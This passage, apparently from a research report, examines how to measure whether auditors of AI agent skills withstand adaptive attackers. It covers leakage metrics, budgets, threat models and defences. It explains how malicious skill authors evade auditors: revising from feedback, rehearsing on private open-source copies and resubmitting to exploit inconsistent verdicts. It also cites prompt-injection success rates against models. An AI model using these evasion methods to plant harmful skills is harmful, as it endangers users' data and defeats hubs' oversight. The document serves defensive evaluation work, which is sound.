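Every score in the previous section comes from skills that stayed the same whatever the auditor decided. But a skill's author can read the verdict, change the skill and submit it again. Measuring protection against such an adaptive attacker requires a test that allows these revisions, and the result depends on what the attacker knows and how many attempts the test allows.

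### Three kinds of test

A fixed-set test, the kind in the previous section, estimates how often the auditor would catch similar skills whose authors don't react.

In a pre-rewritten test, researchers alter malicious skills to make them harder to recognise, without checking the changes against the auditor they will test. They then run that auditor once on each skill. Li and colleagues tested SkillSentry this way on four sets of rewritten skills. Such a test is usually harder than one that uses an ordinary fixed set, but the changes may miss the auditor's particular weaknesses.

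In an adaptive test, the attacker submits a skill, observes how the auditor being tested responds, revises the skill and tries again, up to a stated limit.

A set of skills rewritten to evade one auditor can be an adaptive test of that auditor but only a pre-rewritten test of another. Ji and colleagues rewrote real malicious skills using a method tuned to Cisco's skill-scanner, and detection fell from 99% to 10% for that auditor but only from 84% to 79% for a simple agent-based one. The two auditors work differently, so the tuning may not explain the whole gap. Lan and Xiao's "self-evolving" attacks were likewise adaptive only for the static auditors whose feedback they used.

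*Defense-as-Skill* tested an adaptive attacker with the same kinds of attack, the same number of samples and the same three rounds of refinement that the researchers used when they first built the attacks without a guard. Greater persistence therefore can't explain a change in the success rate.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued for adaptive tests before agent skills existed, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which is about inputs designed to make machine-learning systems err. They consider resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and of very limited value as evidence. In one of their examples, a system fails on one random input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker would search for one deliberately.

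Researchers who study language models have repeated the mistake. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The defences protect a model from harmful requests or planted instructions, so the percentages don't measure how well skill auditors work. But the developers relied on the same kind of evidence that is mostly used to support skill auditors now.

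### What the attacker knows

Carlini and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence state a threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning along similar lines. The goal here is a skill that passes the audit and still does its harm. The attacker's knowledge of the auditor can be at one of three levels:

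| Level of knowledge | What the attacker sees | When this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Whether the auditor blocked the skill | The auditor is a closed service that gives no reasons |
| Detailed findings | Each finding, with its severity and supporting evidence | The hub shows authors the audit report |
| Full source | The auditor's rules, prompts and thresholds | The auditor is open source |

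Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the complete design, because a defender can't count on keeping it secret. They make an exception for small secrets, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. Assuming full knowledge is realistic for the open-source auditors on ClawHub and skillmd.com, since anyone can read their code.

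Because an attacker can always ignore information, an auditor that withstands the best possible attacker with access to its full source should also withstand one who sees only its verdicts. The reverse doesn't follow, so a good result against a poorly informed attacker is weak evidence that an open-source auditor will withstand attackers who can read its code.

Studies of skill auditors assume different attackers. Ji and colleagues assume an attacker with the full source and unlimited computing power. Zhou (2026), in *Proteus*, assumes one who sees the detailed findings and a record of what the skill did in a sandbox, but not the auditor's internal rules. Zhou's reason is that both auditors in the study are open source, so any skill author can reproduce the findings. But an author could also read the rules, so a real attacker might know more than the one Zhou assumes. For a closed service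 that gives no explanations, Zhou treats the measured results as an upper bound.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

The budget limits the attacker's effort. In work on images, it usually limits how far the attacker may change the input. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of error under such a limit:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here x is an original input with correct label y, f is the system under test, and L measures its error. D is a distance between inputs, and ε is the largest change allowed. The attacker picks the altered input x′ that causes the most error, and E averages the result over the original inputs. A fixed-set test leaves out the maximum and scores each x unaltered.

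A limit on distance makes little sense for malware. Its author may change every line as long as the program still does its damage, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. For skills, a more natural budget is the number of rounds, each consisting of one submission and the response to it. Resubmitting an unchanged skill should count as a round too, because auditors that use a language model sometimes reverse their verdict on the same skill.

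Nasr and colleagues object to small budgets and give the attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much trouble it causes. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could overcome in 24 hours offers no real security. By that standard, Zhou's main experiments had a tiny budget. They allowed five rounds, with at most ten tool calls in each, and cost less than a dollar per starting skill.

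A test with a limited budget can still be useful to a hub. If an auditor withstands 50 rounds instead of five, the hub has more chances to notice the attempts, at least when they go through the hub. The disagreement about the right budget matters less if testers report the attacker's success after every round, so that readers can see whether it has levelled off.

### Adaptive leakage

Zhou combines these elements in a quantity called adaptive leakage. It is the probability that an attacker with a given budget turns a starting skill into one that passes the audit and causes verified harm, averaged over starting skills:

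AL_B = E_{s₀∼D} [ Pr( there is a round t ≤ T with b_t = 1 and ℓ_t = 1 | s₀ ) ]

The starting skill s₀ comes from a collection D of malicious skills. The budget B sets the maximum number of rounds, T, and a limit on the attacker's tool calls in each round. The audit result b_t is 1 if the auditor doesn't block the version from round t, which for Zhou means it reports no finding rated high or above. The harm result ℓ_t is 1 if the sandbox records the specific harm the skill was meant to cause, such as a planted secret leaving the machine.

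The probability covers chance variation in the attacker's revisions, the host agent's behaviour and the sandbox. Each value of AL_B applies to one combination of auditor, attacker and host agent, so a more cautious host agent could lower the leakage without any change to the auditor.

An attack succeeds only if the same version of the skill passes the audit and still causes harm. Without the harm condition, an author could always succeed by deleting the harmful part. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware detection, where an altered program counts as a successful attack only if it keeps its malicious behaviour. The skill must also pass the audit because a skill that the auditor blocks never reaches a user through the hub.

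In a small trial by Zhou, a simple program edited five starting skills at random, without feedback. Its versions passed the audit seven times and caused harm once, but no version did both. A test based only on the auditor's verdicts would have counted seven successful attacks.

A skill that passes the audit still counts as a failed attack if its trigger never fires in the sandbox, so the estimate of attack success can be too low.

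### Computing the estimate

To estimate leakage from n starting skills, a tester gives the attacker one run on each, counts the runs that succeed within T rounds, and divides by n. In an invented example with five starting skills and three rounds, the attacker submits each skill unrevised in round 1, and each run ends at its first success.

| Starting skill | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
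| A | Blocked, harmful | Blocked, harmful | **Passed, harmful** |
| B | Blocked, harmful | Passed, harmless | Passed, harmless |
| C | **Passed, harmful** | – | – |
| D | Blocked, harmful | Blocked, harmful | Blocked, harmless |
| E | Blocked, harmful | **Passed, harmful** | – |

Of five skills, one has succeeded by the end of round 1, two by the end of round 2 and three by the end of round 3, so the estimated leakage is 20% for T = 1, 40% for T = 2 and 60% for T = 3. The estimate cannot fall as the budget T grows.

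Skill B doesn't count because its only harmful version failed the audit, though others passed. If the tester had counted every skill that ever passed, the result would have been 80%.

On the unrevised skills alone, the same auditor blocks four out of five, a recall of 80%. Both the 80% recall and the 60% leakage are correct, but publishing only the recall would make the auditor look much better.

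The example also shows why a tester should state whether round 1 tests the original skill or the first revision. Zhou's formal definition starts counting at the first revision, but the pseudocode starts with the original skill. Zhou's headline rates don't separate the starting skills that an auditor would have allowed without revision from those that needed it. Reporting the result for unrevised skills next to the leakage would show how many were in the first group.

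One run per starting skill also can't show how the risk is spread across skills. A leakage of 60% could mean that every skill has a 60% chance of getting past the auditor, or that three in five always get past it and the rest never do. The difference matters to a hub because in the second case the auditor reliably stops some kinds of harm. Repeated runs on each starting skill would distinguish these cases.

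### What Zhou found, and how far to trust it

Within five rounds, 40% to 80% of starting skills succeeded against AI-Infra-Guard and 55% to 90% against SkillVetter, depending on the models used.

These rates are high for such a small budget, but each comes from only 20 starting skills. The 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 61% for the lowest rate (8 out of 20) and about 70% to 97% for the highest (18 out of 20). A tester would need roughly 90 starting skills to estimate a leakage of 40% to within ten percentage points.

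Small samples would be an even bigger problem for an auditor that did well. If none of 20 attacks had succeeded, the same method would still give an interval that reaches 16%, so a developer who reports zero successes in 20 attempts hasn't shown that leakage is close to zero.

Zhou ran eight configurations on the same 20 starting skills, for a total of 160 runs. Some skills were consistently harder to get past the auditor, so the runs are not independent, and adding more models does not make up for having few starting skills. Two skills, for example, failed against AI-Infra-Guard in all four configurations that used it.

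Zhou's choice of starting skills is a further weakness. The selection procedure is also part of the attacker's own method, so the 20 skills may suit this attacker. Zhou lists this as a limitation and leaves a check with independently chosen skills for later. Leakage is an average over the collection D, so a different collection could give a different average even with the same auditor and attacker.

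Harm is also easier to cause in the sandbox than on a well-protected computer. The sandbox ran OpenClaw without additional defences, so once a skill had passed the audit, only the host agent's caution could stop it. On a user's machine, the agent might have to ask for permission, or the network might block connections to unknown addresses. The rates therefore measure how often a skill gets past the auditor and works on an unprotected agent, not how likely a user is to be harmed.

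Other features of the test could make the rates too low. Against AI-Infra-Guard, the share of successful starting skills was still rising at the fifth round in every configuration, so 40% to 80% is no ceiling. Zhou's attacker also couldn't read the auditor's rules, and it is only one attacker. The quantity that a defender would most like to know is the maximum over all attackers with the same budget,

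AL*_B = max_θ AL_B(θ)

where θ stands for the attacker. A test with any particular θ estimates a value that can't exceed this maximum. High leakage is therefore good evidence that an auditor is weak, but low leakage is only as convincing as the attacker who failed.

The study covers two auditors, both of which use a language model to judge the skill. It reports no leakage figures for SkillSpector, Cisco's skill-scanner or the closed services on skills.sh. Zhou also varied the auditor's model between configurations. Yang and colleagues found that the choice of model can greatly change an auditor's accuracy, so it may account for some of the spread between configurations.

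The host agent's model also seems to matter. Zhou describes GPT-5.4-mini as uniformly harder to attack than GLM-5, but the results support this in only three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the attack success rate was 85% with GPT-5.4-mini and 80% with GLM-5, a difference of one starting skill.

Despite these problems, it is unlikely that either auditor has low leakage. Even the lowest interval, for a budget of only five rounds, starts at about 22%. The evidence is much weaker on exactly how high the leakage is and which auditor is better.

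### Whether the better auditor stays better

Zhou's results for AI-Infra-Guard and SkillVetter suggest that adaptive tests can rank auditors in a different order than fixed sets do. Hubs therefore may not be able to rely on fixed sets to choose between auditors.

In the fixed-set comparison by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter had a higher F1 than AI-Infra-Guard with two of three models and a higher recall with all three. In Zhou's tests, attackers got past SkillVetter at least as often in all four matched configurations:

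| Attacker's model | Host agent's model | Success against SkillVetter | Success against AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 | 80% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4-mini | 85% | 50% |
| Kimi-2.6 | GLM-5 | 90% | 70% |
| Kimi-2.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | 55% | 40% |

On average, the attacker succeeded with 78% of starting skills against SkillVetter and 60% against AI-Infra-Guard. The 95% intervals overlap in every row, but only slightly in the row with the 35-point gap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and because both auditors faced the same starting skills, comparing results skill by skill would be more sensitive. The first row is a tie, so the evidence for a reversal comes from three comparisons that use the same starting skills.

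The two studies may not have tested the same SkillVetter. *Seeing Is Not Screening* (2026) cites a Skill Vetter from a different publisher than the one Yang and colleagues name. Zhou identifies the tool only as the open-source SkillVetter used in the ClawHub ecosystem. Two tools with nearly the same name and purpose could easily have different instructions, and Yang and colleagues showed that a few changes to such instructions can alter results considerably.

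The two studies also used different models and different rules for what counts as a block. Yang and colleagues count two medium-severity findings from AI-Infra-Guard as a block, but Zhou does not. The adaptive test therefore applied a more lenient rule to AI-Infra-Guard than the fixed-set test did, and AI-Infra-Guard still did no worse than SkillVetter.

The auditors also differed in how detailed their feedback to the attacker was. AI-Infra-Guard labelled its findings by type of weakness, while SkillVetter gave every finding the same generic rejection code. If anything, the more detailed feedback should have helped the attacker against AI-Infra-Guard.

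The reversal is therefore plausible but unproven. A proper check would measure one version of each auditor, with the same model and settings, both on a fixed set and against an adaptive attacker. It would take few resources compared with the fixed-set studies that researchers have already done, and it would show whether the auditor with the best benchmark score is the right one for a hub to choose.

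### What a claim of strength should state

Leakage measures how well an auditor withstands adaptive attackers, but it has to be read alongside the false-positive rate, because an auditor that blocks everything has zero leakage. Zhou reports no false-positive rates with the leakage figures, so the results can't show whether AI-Infra-Guard's leakage was lower because it identified malicious skills more accurately or because it blocked skills more readily.

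A useful claim needs at least four parts: the leakage, the attacker's budget, the attacker's knowledge and the false-positive rate at the same settings. For example, a developer might report the following invented result:

An attacker who could read the auditor's full source and make 20 submissions per skill succeeded with 12 of 100 starting skills (95% interval 7% to 20%). At the same settings, the auditor blocked 3% of 1,000 benign skills drawn at random from ClawHub.

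Measuring leakage and false alarms at the same settings matters because many auditors have an adjustable threshold or a choice of model. A developer could otherwise measure leakage with a strict configuration and false alarms with a lenient one.

The developer should also say where the starting skills came from, which host agent ran them and how the sandbox confirmed harm. It would help to know who played the attacker. Carlini and colleagues urge people who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it, but a developer has an interest in failing. Nasr and colleagues recommend using human attackers as well as automated ones, because skilled people often break defences that automated attacks can't. No published leakage figure for a skill auditor seems to include human attackers yet.

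A claim in this form can be refuted, which Carlini and colleagues consider essential. If another team uses the same budget and knowledge on comparable skills and succeeds with 50 out of 100, it has refuted the developer's 12%. If the team needs 500 submissions per skill to do so, it has learned about the auditor's limits but hasn't contradicted the claim. Nobody could refute a statement that an auditor "resists adaptive attacks", because it doesn't specify which attacks count.

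Two auditors can still be hard to rank. Suppose one has 10% leakage and blocks 30% of benign skills, while another has 30% leakage and blocks 2%. A company that installs a few skills a month might prefer the first and review the blocked skills by hand. A public hub with tens of thousands of skills could hardly use the first auditor as an automatic gate.

Recall on a fixed set belongs in the report too, since many attackers will keep publishing old skills without revising them. Leakage measures the auditor against authors who do revise, and a hub has to deal with both kinds.

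## Why revision works in the author's favour

An author who revises a malicious skill needs only one version to pass, and each verdict can help with the next version. Making the auditor stricter would also flag legitimate skills, because they do many of the same things. The author's advantage varies by auditor, and recall on a fixed set of skills is a poor guide to its size.

### Repeated attempts

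Suppose each version of a malicious skill passes the audit with the same probability p, regardless of what happened to earlier versions, and every version still does its harm. All T versions fail with probability (1 − p)^T, so the author succeeds within T attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^T

For an auditor with 90% recall, p is 0.1. The author's chance of success is then 41% after five attempts and 88% after twenty.

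Real skills are not all equally likely to pass. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the formula for cases that differ in difficulty, which they use to study how often language models solve problems in several tries:

1 − E[(1 − p)^T]

Here E is the average over all cases, in this setting all malicious skills. With one attempt, only the average of p matters. With more attempts, its spread matters too, as three invented auditors with the same 90% recall show:

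| How p varies between malicious skills | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill has p = 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| p is spread evenly between 0% and 20% | 10% | 39% | 76% | 95% |
| A tenth of skills always pass, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Repeated attempts don't help an author against the last auditor. The first row is the worst case for a hub, because any spread around the same average lowers the author's chance of getting through over several attempts. Even if authors learn nothing between attempts, an auditor with 90% recall can therefore let through anywhere from 10% to 88% of malicious skills after twenty attempts.

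Published results on prompt injection fall between these extremes. They measure how often planted text misleads a language model, not how often a skill passes an audit, but they give success rates for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) has figures for two later models. The last column applies the simple formula to the single-attempt rate:

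| Model | 1 attempt | Several attempts | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the formula's prediction, and the gap is widest after 100 attempts. The most likely reason is that some cases were much harder for the attacker than others.

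*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found that pattern in attempts to make language models answer 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests with tiny success rates accounted for most of the remaining failures. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard requests. Attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, and the average fell faster.

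Even repeated runs can't easily show that an auditor stops a particular skill every time. If a skill passes once in a thousand attempts, a test with 20 attempts has only a 2% chance of revealing that it can pass.

An author may also have more than one malicious skill. An author with 20 skills chosen at random would have an 88% chance of getting at least one past the auditor in the last row of the first table, the same as for 20 attempts in the first row. In practice, one author's skills tend to resemble each other, so the ClawHub account that published more than 300 malicious skills did not give the auditors 300 independent tests.

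An author may even get a rejected skill approved by resubmitting it unchanged, because some auditors' verdicts vary between runs. Yang and colleagues cite a report that skill-scanner changed its verdict on 14% of skills over five runs, even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. Resubmitting the same files does not help against an auditor that uses only fixed rules, because it gives the same verdict every time.

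### What the author learns from a verdict

The simple formula assumes that the fifth version is no better than the first. If p₁ is the chance that the first version passes, and each later pₜ is the chance that version t passes after all the earlier ones have failed, the author succeeds within T attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Suppose feedback raises the author's chance of evading the auditor from 10% on the first attempt to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four. The author then has a 68% chance of succeeding within five attempts, compared with 41% if the chance stays at 10% each time. The auditor's recall on the unrevised skills is 90% in both cases.

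Feedback also weakens the counterexample in which nine-tenths of malicious skills never pass. Those skills never pass as written, but an author who knows what the auditor flagged may be able to write a version that passes.

Revision can also ruin the attack, as Zhou's trial with random edits showed, and Lan and Xiao point out that every version must still do something harmful. Feedback should therefore help most against auditors that judge things an author can change freely, such as wording, and least against those that detect the harm itself. Zhou measured high leakage, which suggests that the two auditors in that study relied heavily on things the attackers could change.

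### Rehearsal on a private copy

A hub can limit how often an author submits a skill, but it cannot count attempts made elsewhere. If the auditor is open source, an author can run it privately, revise the skill until it passes, and send the hub only the finished version. T in the formulas is then the number of private runs, while the hub records only one submission.

The copy can be very accurate. Yang and colleagues' copy of ClawHub's engine matched both the hub's verdicts and its supporting findings, and a thousand runs of it would take less than a minute. At the prices they used, a thousand audits with AI-Infra-Guard would cost about $5 with Qwen3.6 and about $550 with GPT-5.4.

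A private copy of the auditor is less useful if the author does not know the hub's settings. AI-Infra-Guard caught 9.5% of the malicious skills in the relabelled Liu collection with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 72.6% with Qwen3.6. An author who tested a skill with DeepSeek could easily be caught by a hub using Qwen. Results also vary between runs, so a skill that passes once on the private copy may fail on the hub.

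Making auditors closed would make rehearsal harder, but outsiders would see only the verdicts and would struggle to find the auditors' mistakes. Yang and colleagues studied only open-source auditors because they needed to see how each one reached its decisions. They found, for example, that one skill-scanner rule reported undeclared access to the command line even when the skill had declared it, because the rule recognised only one way of writing the declaration. SkillSpector's dependency check often dropped or simplified version numbers, and so warned about vulnerabilities that did not apply to the version in use. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the three closed auditors on skills.sh, which may have similar faults.

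Open-source auditors also let honest authors fix problems before publishing, and companies can use them without sending private skills to anyone else. Closing the source would not remove feedback, because authors could still try again as long as they learned whether the hub accepted a skill. However, the hub would see each attempt.

The case for open source seems stronger, because secrecy leaves the auditor's errors in place and hides them mainly from the people who might report them. However, a hub that uses an open auditor should assume that any skill it receives may already have been tested against that auditor by its author. Direct evidence is limited, and no study appears to have measured leakage for the same auditor with and without attackers having access to a private copy.

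### Operations that honest and malicious skills share

Making the auditor stricter after it misses a malicious skill risks flagging legitimate skills, which also read passwords, contact websites and install software. Cohen (1984) observed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that viruses likewise use the same computer services as ordinary programs. By his definition, even a compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus.

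In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access was only about 1.6 times as likely to match a malicious skill as a benign one. On a hub where 0.16% of skills are malicious, a match would raise the probability that a skill is malicious to 0.26%.

Combining many findings into a score separates the groups better, but they still overlap. Consider an invented auditor that gives each skill a risk score. The scores of benign skills follow a bell curve with a mean of 30, and those of malicious skills follow one with a mean of 60. Both have a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of each group falls within 15 points of its mean. On a hub with 160 malicious and 99,840 benign skills, the choice of threshold has these effects:

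| Block at or above | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 156 | 49,920 |
| 45 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 135 | 15,840 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 80 | 2,271 |
| 75 | 15.9% | 0.13% | 25 | 135 |

Lowering the threshold from 45 to 30 would catch 21 more malicious skills and block about 34,000 more benign ones.

If malicious authors learn to lower their scores by 15 points without losing the harmful effect, while honest authors change nothing, recall at a threshold of 45 drops from 84.1% to 50%. To get back to 84.1%, the hub would have to lower the threshold to 30. That would block half of its benign skills, so the malicious authors' revisions would mostly hurt honest authors.

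Honest authors can revise too, which could make their skills easier to distinguish from malicious ones again. Among the false alarms about a mismatch between a skill's stated scope and its behaviour, Yang and colleagues found that 43% concerned real mismatches, such as overstated features or overly broad permissions, and another 18% concerned missing permission declarations. An honest author could fix many of these in minutes, but a malicious author can tidy up the documentation just as quickly and has a stronger reason to do so.

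A better answer is to improve the score itself, because the trade-off in the table holds only for a given way of scoring skills. Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter that reduced both false alarms and misses with GPT-5.4 on MalSkillBench. Changing the threshold could not have reduced both.

But some overlap would remain even for a perfect reader, because nothing in a package shows who really operates an outside address.

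### What Rice's theorem and Cohen's argument prove

Even with a precise definition of harm, mathematics limits what any auditor can determine about programs. A semantic property describes what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever sends a file to an outside address. The property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

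The theorem does not cover properties of the text, so a pattern rule can determine whether a script contains the word "password". But it can't determine, for every possible script, whether the password will leave the machine.

Cohen reached a similar conclusion about viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs with copies of themselves, possibly altered. Suppose a detector D always reported correctly whether a program was a virus. Cohen imagined a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D reports. If D reports a virus, the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D reports that it is harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector can exist.

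Franz Steinparz pointed out a small gap in the argument, according to Selçuk, Orhan and Batur in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*. If D is a virus, a program that runs D does spread an infection, and D would be right to report it. Cohen later gave a more formal proof based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this question for every program.

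In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans explains a proof that a perfect virus detector cannot exist. Any program P can be modified so that everything it writes goes to temporary copies of files, which prevents P itself from infecting anything. If a final step that infects a real file is then added, the combined program infects that file only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine, for every program, whether it finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

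The proof also applies to the script in the CSV skill if the infection is replaced with an upload of the user's table and P itself is denied any network access. A perfect auditor would again have to determine whether P finishes. Running the script does not solve this problem, because an auditor that stops after a million steps cannot rule out an upload on the next one.

These results concern perfect detectors that must handle every program. They do not show that a detector will be wrong often, or that an attacker can find the cases where it is wrong. Evans points out that a detector could still be right nearly always. Cohen noted that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and any particular scheme can be defeated by some virus. The theoretical limit can be stricter, however. Selçuk and colleagues describe a proof by David Chess and Steve White that some self-altering viruses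 have no error-free detector, even when analysts have a sample.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle a tester could run any program until it finished or returned to an earlier state. This is little help in practice because there are too many possible states. Evans's example, a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory, has 2^131,072 of them, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Selçuk and colleagues describe more useful restrictions. If the length of the virus is bounded, for instance, detection becomes decidable, but it is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

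Practical tools have done well on problems that are undecidable in general. A survey by Selçuk and colleagues describes one that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour and returns either "yes" or "don't know". It detected all 14 variants of two families of email worms, but missed a third family because the prototype could not handle one software library. Another tool, which searches for hidden triggers, found the trigger in every real malware sample its developers tried, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each. The survey reports no test of either tool against authors who revised their programs in response to it.

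A skill hub has a further advantage over a general virus scanner because it can refuse packages that are hard to analyse. It could limit their size, prohibit unreadable files, or accept only scripts in a restricted form. An auditor for such packages could answer "harmless", "harmful" or "unknown", and it could be right every time it answers "harmless" without contradicting the theorem. The drawback is the number of honest skills that would be marked "unknown".

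Undecidability is also a poor explanation for the failures researchers have observed so far. In most of their misses, model-based auditors identified the harmful behaviour but still let the skill through. A better auditor could avoid many of those mistakes without solving the halting problem.

### Instructions without a fixed effect

A hub that prohibited scripts altogether could still have malicious skills, because an agent can write and run its own commands in response to written instructions. Those instructions are in one respect harder to analyse than code, because no rules determine what an agent will do with a sentence in SKILL.md in the way that a programming language's rules determine what a script does in given circumstances.

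The harm from a skill is a function H(s, a, u, e) of the skill s, the agent a, the user's task u and the environment e, which includes files, accounts and permissions. A hub's auditor has only s and must give a single verdict that covers every combination of the other three. An instruction to upload a table does nothing if the agent refuses or has no network access. If the agent complies and is running on an ordinary laptop, the same instruction can leak the data.

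Results for prompt injection suggest how large these differences can be. According to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface and extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The thinking setting may also have differed between the two tests, so the environment may not explain the whole difference, but the results still show that a finding from one setting can be badly wrong for the same model in another.

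An auditor that runs skills can test only a few combinations of agent, task and environment. Five agents, ten tasks and four environments make 200 combinations. At SkillDetonate's average of 153 seconds per run, testing them one after another would take eight and a half hours for a single skill.

The author faces some of the same uncertainty. Most authors do not know which agent a user will run or what files it will find, so a skill that passes the audit may do nothing on many machines. But an author who publishes to thousands of people needs the attack to work on only some of their machines, and can target a common agent and a common kind of file.

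An auditor can assume an agent that follows every instruction, like the test agent Ji and colleagues propose, instead of predicting how each agent will behave. This works well for the CSV skill, because the upload step written in it is suspicious whether or not a particular agent carries it out.

The approach works less well when the dangerous instructions are not in the package. Some skills that Yang and colleagues examined contained instructions to follow comments on proposed code changes, or rules downloaded from elsewhere. Whoever wrote those comments or rules could make an agent that obeyed everything do almost anything. An auditor that assumed the worst would block these merely vulnerable skills along with many other useful ones.

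### Limited budgets and separate audits

An audit also has to finish in reasonable time and at reasonable cost, so auditors limit how much they read. Because of a size limit, skill-scanner sometimes failed to give its model a skill's instructions. Yang and colleagues also describe a malicious skill that three auditors missed because each skipped the file with the harmful content.

A hub has to pay to audit every skill, while a malicious author pays only to test their own. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, the hub audits 625 skills for each malicious one. At $0.55 per audit, it spends about $346 per malicious skill. For the same money, the author of that skill could run the same auditor on it 625 times before submitting it. A more expensive audit would not change this ratio, because it would raise the hub's and the author's costs by the same factor.

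If a hub uses a light audit to choose which skills get a more intensive one, it spends fewer resources per malicious skill, but its protection then depends on how well the light audit holds up when authors revise their skills to evade it.

Most auditors also judge each skill separately, although a user may install several that work together. Yang and colleagues cite three studies of attacks in which each skill passes by itself and the harm comes from the combination. The 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub form about 3.6 billion pairs, too many to audit individually, so SkillProbe compares short tags instead of complete packages. A user with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, which would be feasible to check, but an auditor that receives one package at a time has no information about the other 19 skills.

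## Making an auditor harder to adapt to

An author who revises a malicious skill relies on feedback, repeated attempts, a private copy of the auditor, and content that the auditor doesn't read. Hubs and auditor developers can reduce each of these advantages, but for most of the possible measures, nobody appears to have published a test against an author who adapts to them.

### Withholding the findings

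A hub can tell authors that it blocked a skill without telling them why, which leaves a malicious author to guess what to change.

In one of Zhou's comparisons, an attacker who saw detailed findings succeeded with 85.0% of starting skills within five rounds, and one who saw only verdicts succeeded with 42.9%. The large apparent benefit of withholding findings is uncertain because the samples are small and don't match. The first figure is 17 out of 20. The second can't come from a sample of 20, but it equals 3 out of 7, and Zhou's cost breakdown lists seven starting skills for the weaker attackers. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 64% to 95% and 16% to 75%.

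The stronger attacker also received reports of what each version had done in the sandbox, which the weaker one did not, so some of the gap between them probably comes from those reports rather than the findings. A hub can't withhold that information, because skill authors can run their own skills and see whether they work. The comparison used SkillVetter, whose findings were less informative than most because it gave every finding the same generic code.

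A smaller experiment against AI-Infra-Guard withheld only the details of the findings, and the attacker succeeded with three of the five starting skills instead of four. Withholding findings may slow an attacker down, but a difference of one skill is too small to show by how much.

Hiding an auditor's findings does little if a skill's author can run the auditor privately. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) is a free, open-source program that runs several skill auditors and passes their results to a further reviewer, which it calls a judge. OpenClaw includes a ready-made "clawhub" profile, so an author can probably get findings close to ClawHub's without submitting anything. ClawHub would have to make its auditors private or change them before hiding their findings could have much effect.

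Hiding the reasons for a flag would hurt honest authors more than attackers. In the earlier example of a hub with 100,000 skills, the auditor blocks about 42 benign skills for every malicious one, and the benign skills' authors would all have to guess what was wrong. OpenClaw lets authors request a rescan or appeal, but it asks them to explain what they changed or why the flag is incorrect, which is hard to do without knowing what the auditor flagged.

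Users need the findings too. When ClawHub gives a skill the status "Review", OpenClaw tells users to read the findings before they install it. A hub could show the findings for published skills and hide them for blocked ones, but a malicious author could still learn from the findings it shows.

### Submission limits and publisher identity

Limiting submissions gives an author fewer chances to get past the auditor. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, lowering the limit from 20 submissions to three reduces the chance that at least one passes from 88% to 27%.

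Zhou's results suggest that the benefit of limiting submissions would depend on the auditor. More than half of the attacker's successes against SkillVetter came in the first two rounds, while most of those against AI-Infra-Guard came in rounds three to five. A limit of two submissions would therefore have prevented most successes against AI-Infra-Guard but fewer than half of those against SkillVetter. The attacker who saw only verdicts gained nothing after the second round, even with ten rounds allowed. A limit might therefore add little where a hub already withholds findings, although seven starting skills are too few to be sure.

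These estimates assume that the author can't rehearse on a private copy of the auditor.

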